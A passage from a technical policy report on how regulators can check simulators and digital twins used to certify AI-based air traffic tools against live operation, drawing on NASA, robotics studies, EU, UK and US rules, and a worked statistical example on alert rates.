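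These results come from live use and are mainly compared with those of the older system, not with the model's own results before deployment. NASA does collect the data for the second comparison. Its monitoring software tracks each model's accuracy in offline validation and in live use, and separates live predictions by whether their inputs were correct. In one example for departure runways, 66 of 96 predictions had entirely correct inputs, and 87.9 per cent of those were right. Another 27 had at least one wrong input, and 81.5 per cent of those were right. That difference amounts to about two flights, so it is not a reliable estimate of the effect of wrong inputs. The share of predictions with at least one wrong input, 28 per cent, is more striking.

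An input can be wrong because a flight leaves the area by a different route from the one the system expected. A test that uses the route each aircraft eventually flew would remove this error and make the model look better than it will be in service. Coupe and colleagues also warn that performance will fall if engineers clean the historical data in ways they do not repeat on the live feed.

Conditions at the airport can also make the two sets of results hard to compare. At nearby Dallas Love Field, construction left only one runway in use for most of the evaluation. This made predicting the runway trivial, so the researchers excluded the airport from that part of the analysis. A provider that compared average accuracy before and after the construction began could have concluded that the model had improved in service.

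Some outputs cannot be checked against a known correct answer. One of the models predicts how long an aircraft would taxi if nothing delayed it, but most aircraft are delayed. Coupe and colleagues could only compare its predictions with the older system's, which were about a minute and a half shorter on average, and could not tell which were more accurate. Conflict warnings are also hard to check, because once a controller acts on one, no one can observe whether the conflict would have happened.

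The NASA evaluation shows that comparing performance before deployment with performance in use is practical, at least for outputs that engineers can soon check. But these models support traffic planning, and the evaluation measured their accuracy and did not test a prediction of safety.

### Robots and road vehicles

Robotics researchers can run the same task in simulation and in the real world, so their comparisons are more direct. In the 2025 studies by Badithela and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, the correlation between paired simulated and real results ranged from near zero to nearly perfect.

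A correlation that seems respectable can still leave many failures unpredicted. Suppose a system fails in 10 per cent of cases both in simulation and in reality, so its average performance is the same in both. If the correlation is 0.59, as in one of the robot arm tests, then of every 100 cases the system fails in reality, it also fails only about 63 in simulation and passes the other 37.

Older work that estimated reliability did not compare simulated results with real ones. Dong and colleagues studied an underwater vehicle that has to recognise six kinds of object, using a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank. They expected to be able to reproduce the experiments in the real tank. They also applied their method to a physical ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, and the reliability estimates stabilised as they sampled more data. This shows that the method works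 on data from a real robot, but it does not check the simulated estimate, because the two robots do different jobs. To check that estimate, researchers would have to send the underwater vehicle through the same mission in both tanks and count its mistakes.

Bloomfield and colleagues tested the same golf cart driving system in a virtual simulator and in a laboratory. The tests date from 2020, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The simulator missed three of the problems found in the laboratory but predicted another. In both settings, the cart's estimates of distance varied widely, particularly for close objects.

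The laboratory also introduced errors. The room was small, so the researchers scaled down the cart's speeds and safety distances. The cart's sensors then had to measure distances shorter than those in the specification, and their readings became much less consistent. So when a simulator and a physical test disagree, the physical test is not always the better guide to behaviour in service. The cart never drove on a track or a road, so the study does not show whether the simulator or the laboratory would have better predicted its behaviour there.

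### What carries over to ground-based systems

Much of the worst disagreement between simulated and real results in robotics comes from images, as in Dolgov's spacecraft tests and the golf cart's trouble recognising a car. A conflict tool instead receives messages, which engineers can copy exactly in simulation, so these failures are poor evidence against simulating a ground-based system.

Replaying archived messages exactly can still give the system the wrong inputs. It has to receive the information available at the time, including flight plans that later changed and forecasts that turned out to be wrong, but an archive may keep only the corrected versions. The archive may also contain errors that were not in the original instructions. Keane and colleagues describe recorded clearances in which "descend when ready" appears as "descend now". Because this error would make a simulated aircraft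 descend too early, they use radar data to estimate when the real pilot began to descend.

Other lessons from robotics apply with little change. Timing errors and unexpected equipment behaviour, which affected the golf cart tests, could also affect a simulated control centre. The robot studies are much less useful for predicting how human controllers will behave, because nobody in them had to decide whether to follow the machine's advice.

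### Which kinds of agreement the evidence supports

There is evidence that simulated and real results agree on average performance, but only for particular systems and measures. The Bluebird twin reproduces the college exercises closely and real descents moderately well. Some robot simulators predict average real performance accurately enough to reduce the need for physical trials, while others are almost useless. A developer therefore cannot assume that one simulator is accurate because another is, or that a simulator that predicts descent rates well also predicts missed conflicts well.

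Developers often use simulation to choose between designs, but none of the air traffic studies tests whether it ranks them correctly. Such a test would need results for several designs from both the simulator and real operation. NASA's side-by-side evaluation is a good model for the part in real operation. In Singh's experiments, networks that predicted a robot's motion more accurately often produced worse walking controllers, so a better score on a convenient measure may not identify the better product.

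The evidence is mixed on how well simulation predicts which cases will fail. Luo and colleagues' simulator was very good at identifying the intersections where a self-driving car would come closest to other vehicles. Predictions for the robot arm and golf cart were much weaker. No comparable results exist for the Bluebird agents or the European airport tools, because none of them has a published list of live failures to compare with the simulated ones.

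None of these studies shows that simulated and real results agree on rare failures. NASA's evaluation at Dallas-Fort Worth covered more than 250,000 flights, enough to reveal errors that occur once in 10,000 flights, but the published results are averages and overall accuracies. Comparing the largest live errors with the largest offline ones would be an easy first step. Even a sample of that size is too small to reveal failures as rare as the one that stopped the UK's flight plan software in 2023.

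## How a regulator can check a simulation against real operation

One simulator's accuracy is a poor guide to another's, so a regulator has to check each one against the operation it is meant to reproduce. European, UK and US rules give regulators some power to ask for such a check, but none sets a standard for simulated hours.

### European rules on changing a service

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (European Commission, 2017) covers changes to the people, procedures and equipment behind an air traffic service. A provider of a supporting service, such as flow management, must show with sufficient confidence that the changed service will behave, and continue to behave, only as specified in a specified context. Air traffic control providers have a stricter duty, which would apply to the conflict tool. They must argue that the change meets defined safety criteria and will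 continue to meet them.

Simulation helps only as far as the simulated context matches the specified one. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017, since amended) calls for tests that consider the actual contexts of use, and states that tests in one context may not support use in another. It also calls for evidence from known versions of each component, and does not accept compliance with a standard as sufficient for adequate assurance.

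The same guidance treats simulation as an ordinary way to measure the effect of a change in advance. In one example, a control tower replaces paper flight strips with screens. Nobody can calculate how this will affect the accident rate, so the provider uses a proxy, a measurable quantity known to influence risk. The proxy is the time controllers spend looking down, which the provider measures in real-time exercises with paper strips and with screens.

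EASA accepts a proxy only if the provider can assess how a change affects it, before and after making the change. This is probably the most useful requirement for checking a simulator, because it leads the provider to choose quantities that engineers can measure in the simulator and again in the control room. The guidance includes no standard for how closely the two measurements should agree.

### European rules on equipment

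Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768 covers the equipment itself. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for ATM/ANS Equipment* (2024), which combines the regulation with guidance, states that equipment that enables controllers to separate aircraft needs a certificate from the agency. The conflict tool would probably need one, although during a transition period the provider can issue its own statement for new equipment instead. Flow management equipment needs only a statement of compliance, which the provider normally issues under the national authority's oversight.

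An applicant for a certificate must propose how it will demonstrate compliance. EASA's guidance lists simulation among the possible tests, along with laboratory tests and tests on related equipment. In-service experience is not on the list, although bad experience with similar equipment can lead the agency to impose special conditions. Simulation therefore has a clearer formal place in equipment certification than the service record it might replace, although the list includes no credit for accumulated hours of either kind.

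The applicant must also verify before each test that the test equipment is adequate and properly calibrated. Under the guidance, the applicant should state the name and version of each software tool used for analyses, its assumptions and limits, and how the applicant validated it. EASA may witness any test or carry it out itself. A simulator is arguably test equipment, so EASA could use these provisions to demand a comparison with live traffic, but they do not specify what result would be good enough.

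Retraining is a weak point in the regulator's oversight. Under the guidance on statements of compliance, a software change is major if it adds or modifies functions, introduces new technology or relies on a new means of compliance. Retraining a flow model on last year's traffic may do none of these. The provider could then classify the change as minor and keep its existing statement, as long as it records that the equipment still complies. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its AI rulemaking, lists both regulations for amendment, so this may change.

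An equipment certificate can't settle whether a simulator represents a particular control centre, so the local authority that reviews the change still has to ask that question. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that the safety of an AI-based system depends on other systems, the people involved and the context, and so is not an intrinsic property of the system.

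### The UK, the US and the independence of the overseer

The UK kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373, which the CAA enforces. The newer equipment rules in Regulation 2023/1768 do not apply there because the UK left the EU before the Commission adopted them. The CAA recommends assurance cases, structured arguments that link a claim to its evidence, but it has not published how many simulated hours count as one hour of real operation.

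In the United States, the safety management manual of the FAA's Air Traffic Organization requires staff to predict the risk that will remain after a change, then monitor operations to check the prediction. This is close in principle to the European duty to show that safety criteria remain satisfied.

The main difference is that the FAA both operates the air traffic system and oversees it. Its oversight office, created in 2005, is separate from the operator, but both answer to the same administrator. If a simulation turns out to have been too optimistic, the agency has to announce that a system it bought, deployed and promoted is less safe than it expected. Its staff may be entirely honest about this, but outsiders can't easily tell. An outside body could hold the predictions the simulator made before deployment, compare them with results from real operation, and publish what it finds.

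The CAA is independent of NATS, but NATS helped to build the Bluebird twin and holds the recordings it is based on. If the CAA used that twin to check a NATS tool, the check would depend on NATS's assumptions. A regulator therefore needs its own access to raw data and people who can analyse it, as well as a separate chain of command.

### The Bluebird assurance case

Keane and colleagues are building an assurance case for the twin. Its top-level claim is that the twin is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. The case defines each term in that claim. The airspace runs from 19,500 to 66,000 feet, the traffic is civil, and the intended use is to predict what would happen after a given instruction, so that developers can train and test AI agents. The researchers want to exclude emergency flights, among others, from the data, so a regulator couldn't use the twin, as defined, to support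 a claim about emergencies.

The argument has four parts. The first compares the processed data with the real world, the second compares the twin's replay with the processed data, and the third compares the twin's predicted paths with the replay. The fourth examines the agents that depend on those predictions. This makes faults easier to locate, because if the replay is right and the predicted path is wrong, the fault is in the predictor. However, each comparison relies on the previous one being correct, so an error in the processed data could go undetected in all the later checks.

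| Subject | Evidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Live data feed | Comparison with historical data for the same period | An acceptable limit, with no value given |
| Traffic scenarios written by a language model | Whether each scenario has the requested aircraft, routes and interactions | 100 per cent |
| Most likely path of an aircraft | Average error after six seconds, and from one instruction to the next | Better than BADA, the standard performance model |
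| Range of possible paths | How often the real value falls inside the predicted 95 per cent range | 95 per cent |
| Connection to an agent | Delay in exchanging messages | Ideally within one radar cycle, about six seconds |
| Agent's safety | Whether aircraft keep the required separation | At all times |
| Agent's other performance | Measures such as fuel burn and handover to the next sector | Equal to experienced controllers |

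Many of these checks draw on EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Some of the thresholds would be more useful to a regulator than others. Beating BADA shows that the twin is an improvement, but both models could still be too inaccurate for a particular safety claim. The 95 per cent range is a better test because the twin can fail it even while outperforming BADA. None of the thresholds limits the difference between a tool's simulated and real failure rates.

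Keane and colleagues describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it has to meet, and they do not yet claim that the twin is assured. For operational use, they expect stricter thresholds, a deliberate search for failures and measures of the worst errors instead of the average. They also leave open whether anyone can assure the twin separately from each agent, since the two together may behave in ways that tests of either one alone would not reveal. Until that is settled, a regulator that accepts the twin for one agent should not assume that it is suitable for another.

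### Two established ways to judge a simulator

Other industries have more developed methods. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It lets manufacturers submit results from a "virtual toolchain" (a linked set of models and simulation software) if they can show that it is credible. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the same subject.

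NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that flight, a piece of foam struck the shuttle, and engineers assessed the strike partly with a model whose test data came from pieces hundreds of times smaller. The original 2008 edition of the standard, which NASA has since revised, scores a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors.

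The two methods go through similar steps. Verification asks whether the software solves its equations correctly, and validation asks whether the answers match reality.

| Step | EU vehicle regulation | NASA-STD-7009, 2008 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what is at stake | Consider how an error in the toolchain could affect safety, and how much the approval relies on it | Consider the harm from a wrong decision, and how much the simulation influences it |
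| Trace the data | Document the source, quality and coverage of the data, and how engineers calibrated the models | Score the origin of the inputs |
| Verify the software | Check the code, numerical errors and sensitivity to inputs | Score verification, and how well the sensitivities are known |
| Validate the results | Choose measures, set the required accuracy and compare with physical tests | Score validation, with 4 for agreement with real-world data |
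| State the uncertainty | Estimate uncertainty in the inputs, the models and the results | Score the uncertainty estimate |
| Examine the organisation | Document the team's expertise and control of releases | Score staff qualifications, management and the simulation's past use |
| Reach a decision | The authority reviews the documents and may run physical tests | The lowest of the eight scores becomes the overall score, and the decision-maker judges whether it is enough |

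NASA uses the lowest score as the overall score, which is a good way to avoid averaging away a serious weakness. Suppose a simulator for the conflict tool scores 4 for its inputs, because they are real recordings, but 1 for validation, because nobody has compared its simulated controllers with real ones. Its overall score is 1. A regulator would most like to know whether real operation confirmed a simulation's predictions, and the scale also gives a high score for past use when mission data later did so.

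The vehicle regulation has legal force and requires manufacturers to report on vehicles in service. Its weakness as a model for air traffic control is that it relies on physical tests. A vehicle authority can send a car towards a dummy pedestrian on a test track, but an aviation regulator can't put two airliners on a collision course, so it has to check the simulation mostly by comparing it with recorded and live traffic.

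### Fixing the claim and tracing the assumptions

A regulator could combine these methods into a procedure for ground-based systems. Most parts of the procedure described here have a basis in existing rules or practice, but no regulator has adopted the whole, and its numbers are illustrative.

The regulator and provider agree the claim, the measurements and the tolerances before either has seen the results. According to EASA's guidance, a requirement for accuracy of five metres is incomplete unless it specifies how often the system must achieve it, because no real system can always do so. For the conflict tool, an adequate tolerance might be that predicted positions five minutes ahead are within one mile in 95 per cent of cases, separately for level, climbing and descending aircraft. The agreement should also state what happens if the simulator misses the tolerance, because otherwise there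 will be a strong temptation to decide that the tolerance was too strict.

The provider then traces every input and assumption to its source. Both established methods require this, and Keane and colleagues show why the record should include the rules used to clean the data. If two aircraft appear under one callsign by mistake, their combined track seems to jump at an impossible speed, and a filter may delete valid data that a live tool might still receive. The synthesis adds a list of every assumption the simulator shares with the tool, such as a common model of radar errors. The regulator should ask for each one to be checked directly against real data.

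### Recordings the builders have not seen

The regulator can next compare the simulator with recordings that weren't used to build it. Keane and colleagues suggest keeping some sectors or periods out of an agent's training data, and a provider can do the same when building the simulator. But a provider that owns the whole archive can't easily prove that its engineers never looked at a particular day. A simple solution is to freeze the simulator and test it on traffic from the following months, which could not have influenced it. The regulator should choose the days and include some with storms, heavy traffic and equipment faults.

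A regulator can also test a simulator against past incidents. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend injecting faults based on known incidents when trials may have missed critical situations. The regulator can go further and check whether the simulator could have produced an incident without an engineer writing it in. A simulator whose controllers never press the wrong button could not have produced the UK failure of December 2014, however accurately it modelled aircraft.

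Reproducing a famous incident is weak evidence that a simulation matches real operation, because its builders may have added the incident after reading the report. Regulators receive many reports of minor incidents that never become public, and could withhold some of these from the builders to test the simulation.

### Independent reruns and version control

The regulator also needs to know that the submitted results are genuine and complete. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has a useful approach. Under its *supporting protocol safe driving crash avoidance virtual testing* (2025), a manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests, then uses the simulation to predict how the car will perform across a grid of situations. Euro NCAP selects cells from this grid at random, obtains the manufacturer's virtual data for them and physically tests the car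 in the same situations.

An aviation regulator could rerun a random sample of the provider's simulated hours on a separate copy of the simulator. If 5 per cent of the submitted results were wrong, a sample of 59 runs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong result. The rerun would show whether the results are reproducible, but it would repeat every flaw in the simulator. The regulator should therefore also select random hours of shadow operation and compare the simulator's predictions for those hours with the tool's live outputs.

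All of this evidence applies only to the versions of the tool, simulator, traffic data and local adaptation data that produced it. Between the applicant's verification and a witnessed test, Regulation 2023/1768 already forbids changes that would affect the test. The synthesis extends this rule to the whole period in which the provider claims credit. If engineers improve the simulator, they should repeat the earlier comparisons, because a better storm model may also change how simulated ordinary traffic behaves.

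### Live results and the withdrawal of credit

Before deployment, the provider should submit to the regulator its predictions of how often the tool will give a false warning, how early it will warn, and how often controllers will reject its advice. Engineers then count the same events in live use, using the same definitions. European providers already have to monitor whether their safety criteria are still met, and comparing the counts with the predictions would also test the simulator.

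If the live results fall outside the tolerance, the regulator should withdraw credit for the claims that depended on the faulty part of the simulation. The provider might then have to switch the tool off, or it might only have to restore an extra controller, return to advisory use in one sector or collect the hours of real operation that simulation had replaced. The regulator should also review any other product that relied on the same simulator.

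EASA can order providers to act when evidence shows that equipment may compromise safety, but existing powers do not quite cover a simulator that is wrong while the tool still performs acceptably. The original approval should therefore include the terms for withdrawal. The agency may be able to do this for machine learning under Regulation 2023/1768, which lets it attach special conditions to equipment with novel design features.

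### A worked example

Suppose a simulator predicts that the conflict tool will give 4 nuisance alerts per 1,000 hours. A nuisance alert is a warning after which neither aircraft receives an instruction and the two pass safely. The regulator and provider agree beforehand that the simulator is close enough if the live rate is no higher than 6 per 1,000 hours. Five control centres then use the tool for a total of 10,000 hours over about twelve weeks and record 52 nuisance alerts.

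The simulator predicted 40. If alerts occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 52 or more is

P(*N* ≥ 52) = Σ e⁻⁴⁰ 40ᵏ / *k*!, summed over *k* = 52, 53, 54, …

This is about 3.9 per cent, or 1 in 26. Such a result is fairly surprising if the simulator is right, but a regulator that checks many predictions will see some like it by chance.

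A live count of 52 alerts against a predicted 40 is less surprising if the assumptions are relaxed. If the tool always warns twice about the same aircraft, there were only 26 independent events against a predicted 20, and the chance of a count at least this high rises to 11 per cent. The prediction may also be imprecise. If it came from only 10,000 simulated hours with 40 alerts, a live count at least this much higher would arise about 13 per cent of the time even if the simulated and live rates were the same.

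The 95 per cent confidence interval for the live rate runs from 3.9 to 6.8 per 1,000 hours, which includes the prediction of 4 but extends above the agreed limit of 6. The regulator should keep the current restrictions, ask for more hours and look at the categories it and the provider fixed in advance. It should not yet confirm the simulator or withdraw credit.

The counts in each category may matter more than the total. Suppose the simulator predicted 30 alerts in ordinary weather and 10 in storms, and the centres recorded 31 and 21. The prediction for ordinary weather was almost exactly right. The chance of 21 or more alerts when 10 are expected is about 1 in 630, so the simulator probably misrepresents storms. The regulator should withdraw credit for claims about storms and leave the rest in place. If it had searched through hundreds of categories after seeing the data, a result like this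 would be much weaker evidence.

If there is no such pattern and the rate stays the same, the five centres will have recorded 208 alerts after 40,000 hours, or about eleven months. The simulator predicted 160. If that prediction were right, the chance of so large an excess would be about 1 in 6,300, so the prediction is almost certainly wrong. But the confidence interval will have narrowed to between 4.5 and just under 6.0 alerts per 1,000 hours, which is inside the tolerance. A statistical test alone would lead the regulator to reject the simulator, even though it is accurate enough for the purpose. The provider should correct the simulator, and the regulator can leave the credit for this claim in place.

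### Rare missed conflicts

Suppose the same simulator predicts one missed conflict per 100,000 hours, and the centres record none in their first 10,000 hours. The chance of recording none is 90 per cent if the simulator is right, and 37 per cent if the real rate is ten times higher. The regulator can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one per 3,300 hours, which is thirty times the predicted rate.

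Close agreement on nuisance alerts would be little evidence that the simulator also reproduces missed conflicts. Most nuisance alerts come from ordinary traffic, which a simulator built from recordings should reproduce well. A missed conflict may happen only when an unusual descent, a late position report and a distracted controller coincide. The simulator can produce the right number of nuisance alerts without ever producing that combination.

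Disagreement between the simulation and real operation can be more informative than agreement. If the live tool gives more nuisance alerts than the simulation predicted because real position errors are larger than simulated ones, the same errors will probably make some real conflicts look safe. The regulator should then also doubt the predicted miss rate, even though nobody has seen a miss.

The regulator can also compare how often the tool comes close to missing a conflict, which happens more often than an actual miss. For example, it can count correct warnings that arrive with less than two minutes left. Suppose the simulator predicts 20 of these late warnings in 10,000 hours and the centres record 45. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The tool has still caught every conflict, but its warnings are late more than twice as often as predicted, so the regulator should withdraw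 credit for the claim about missed conflicts before the tool misses one.
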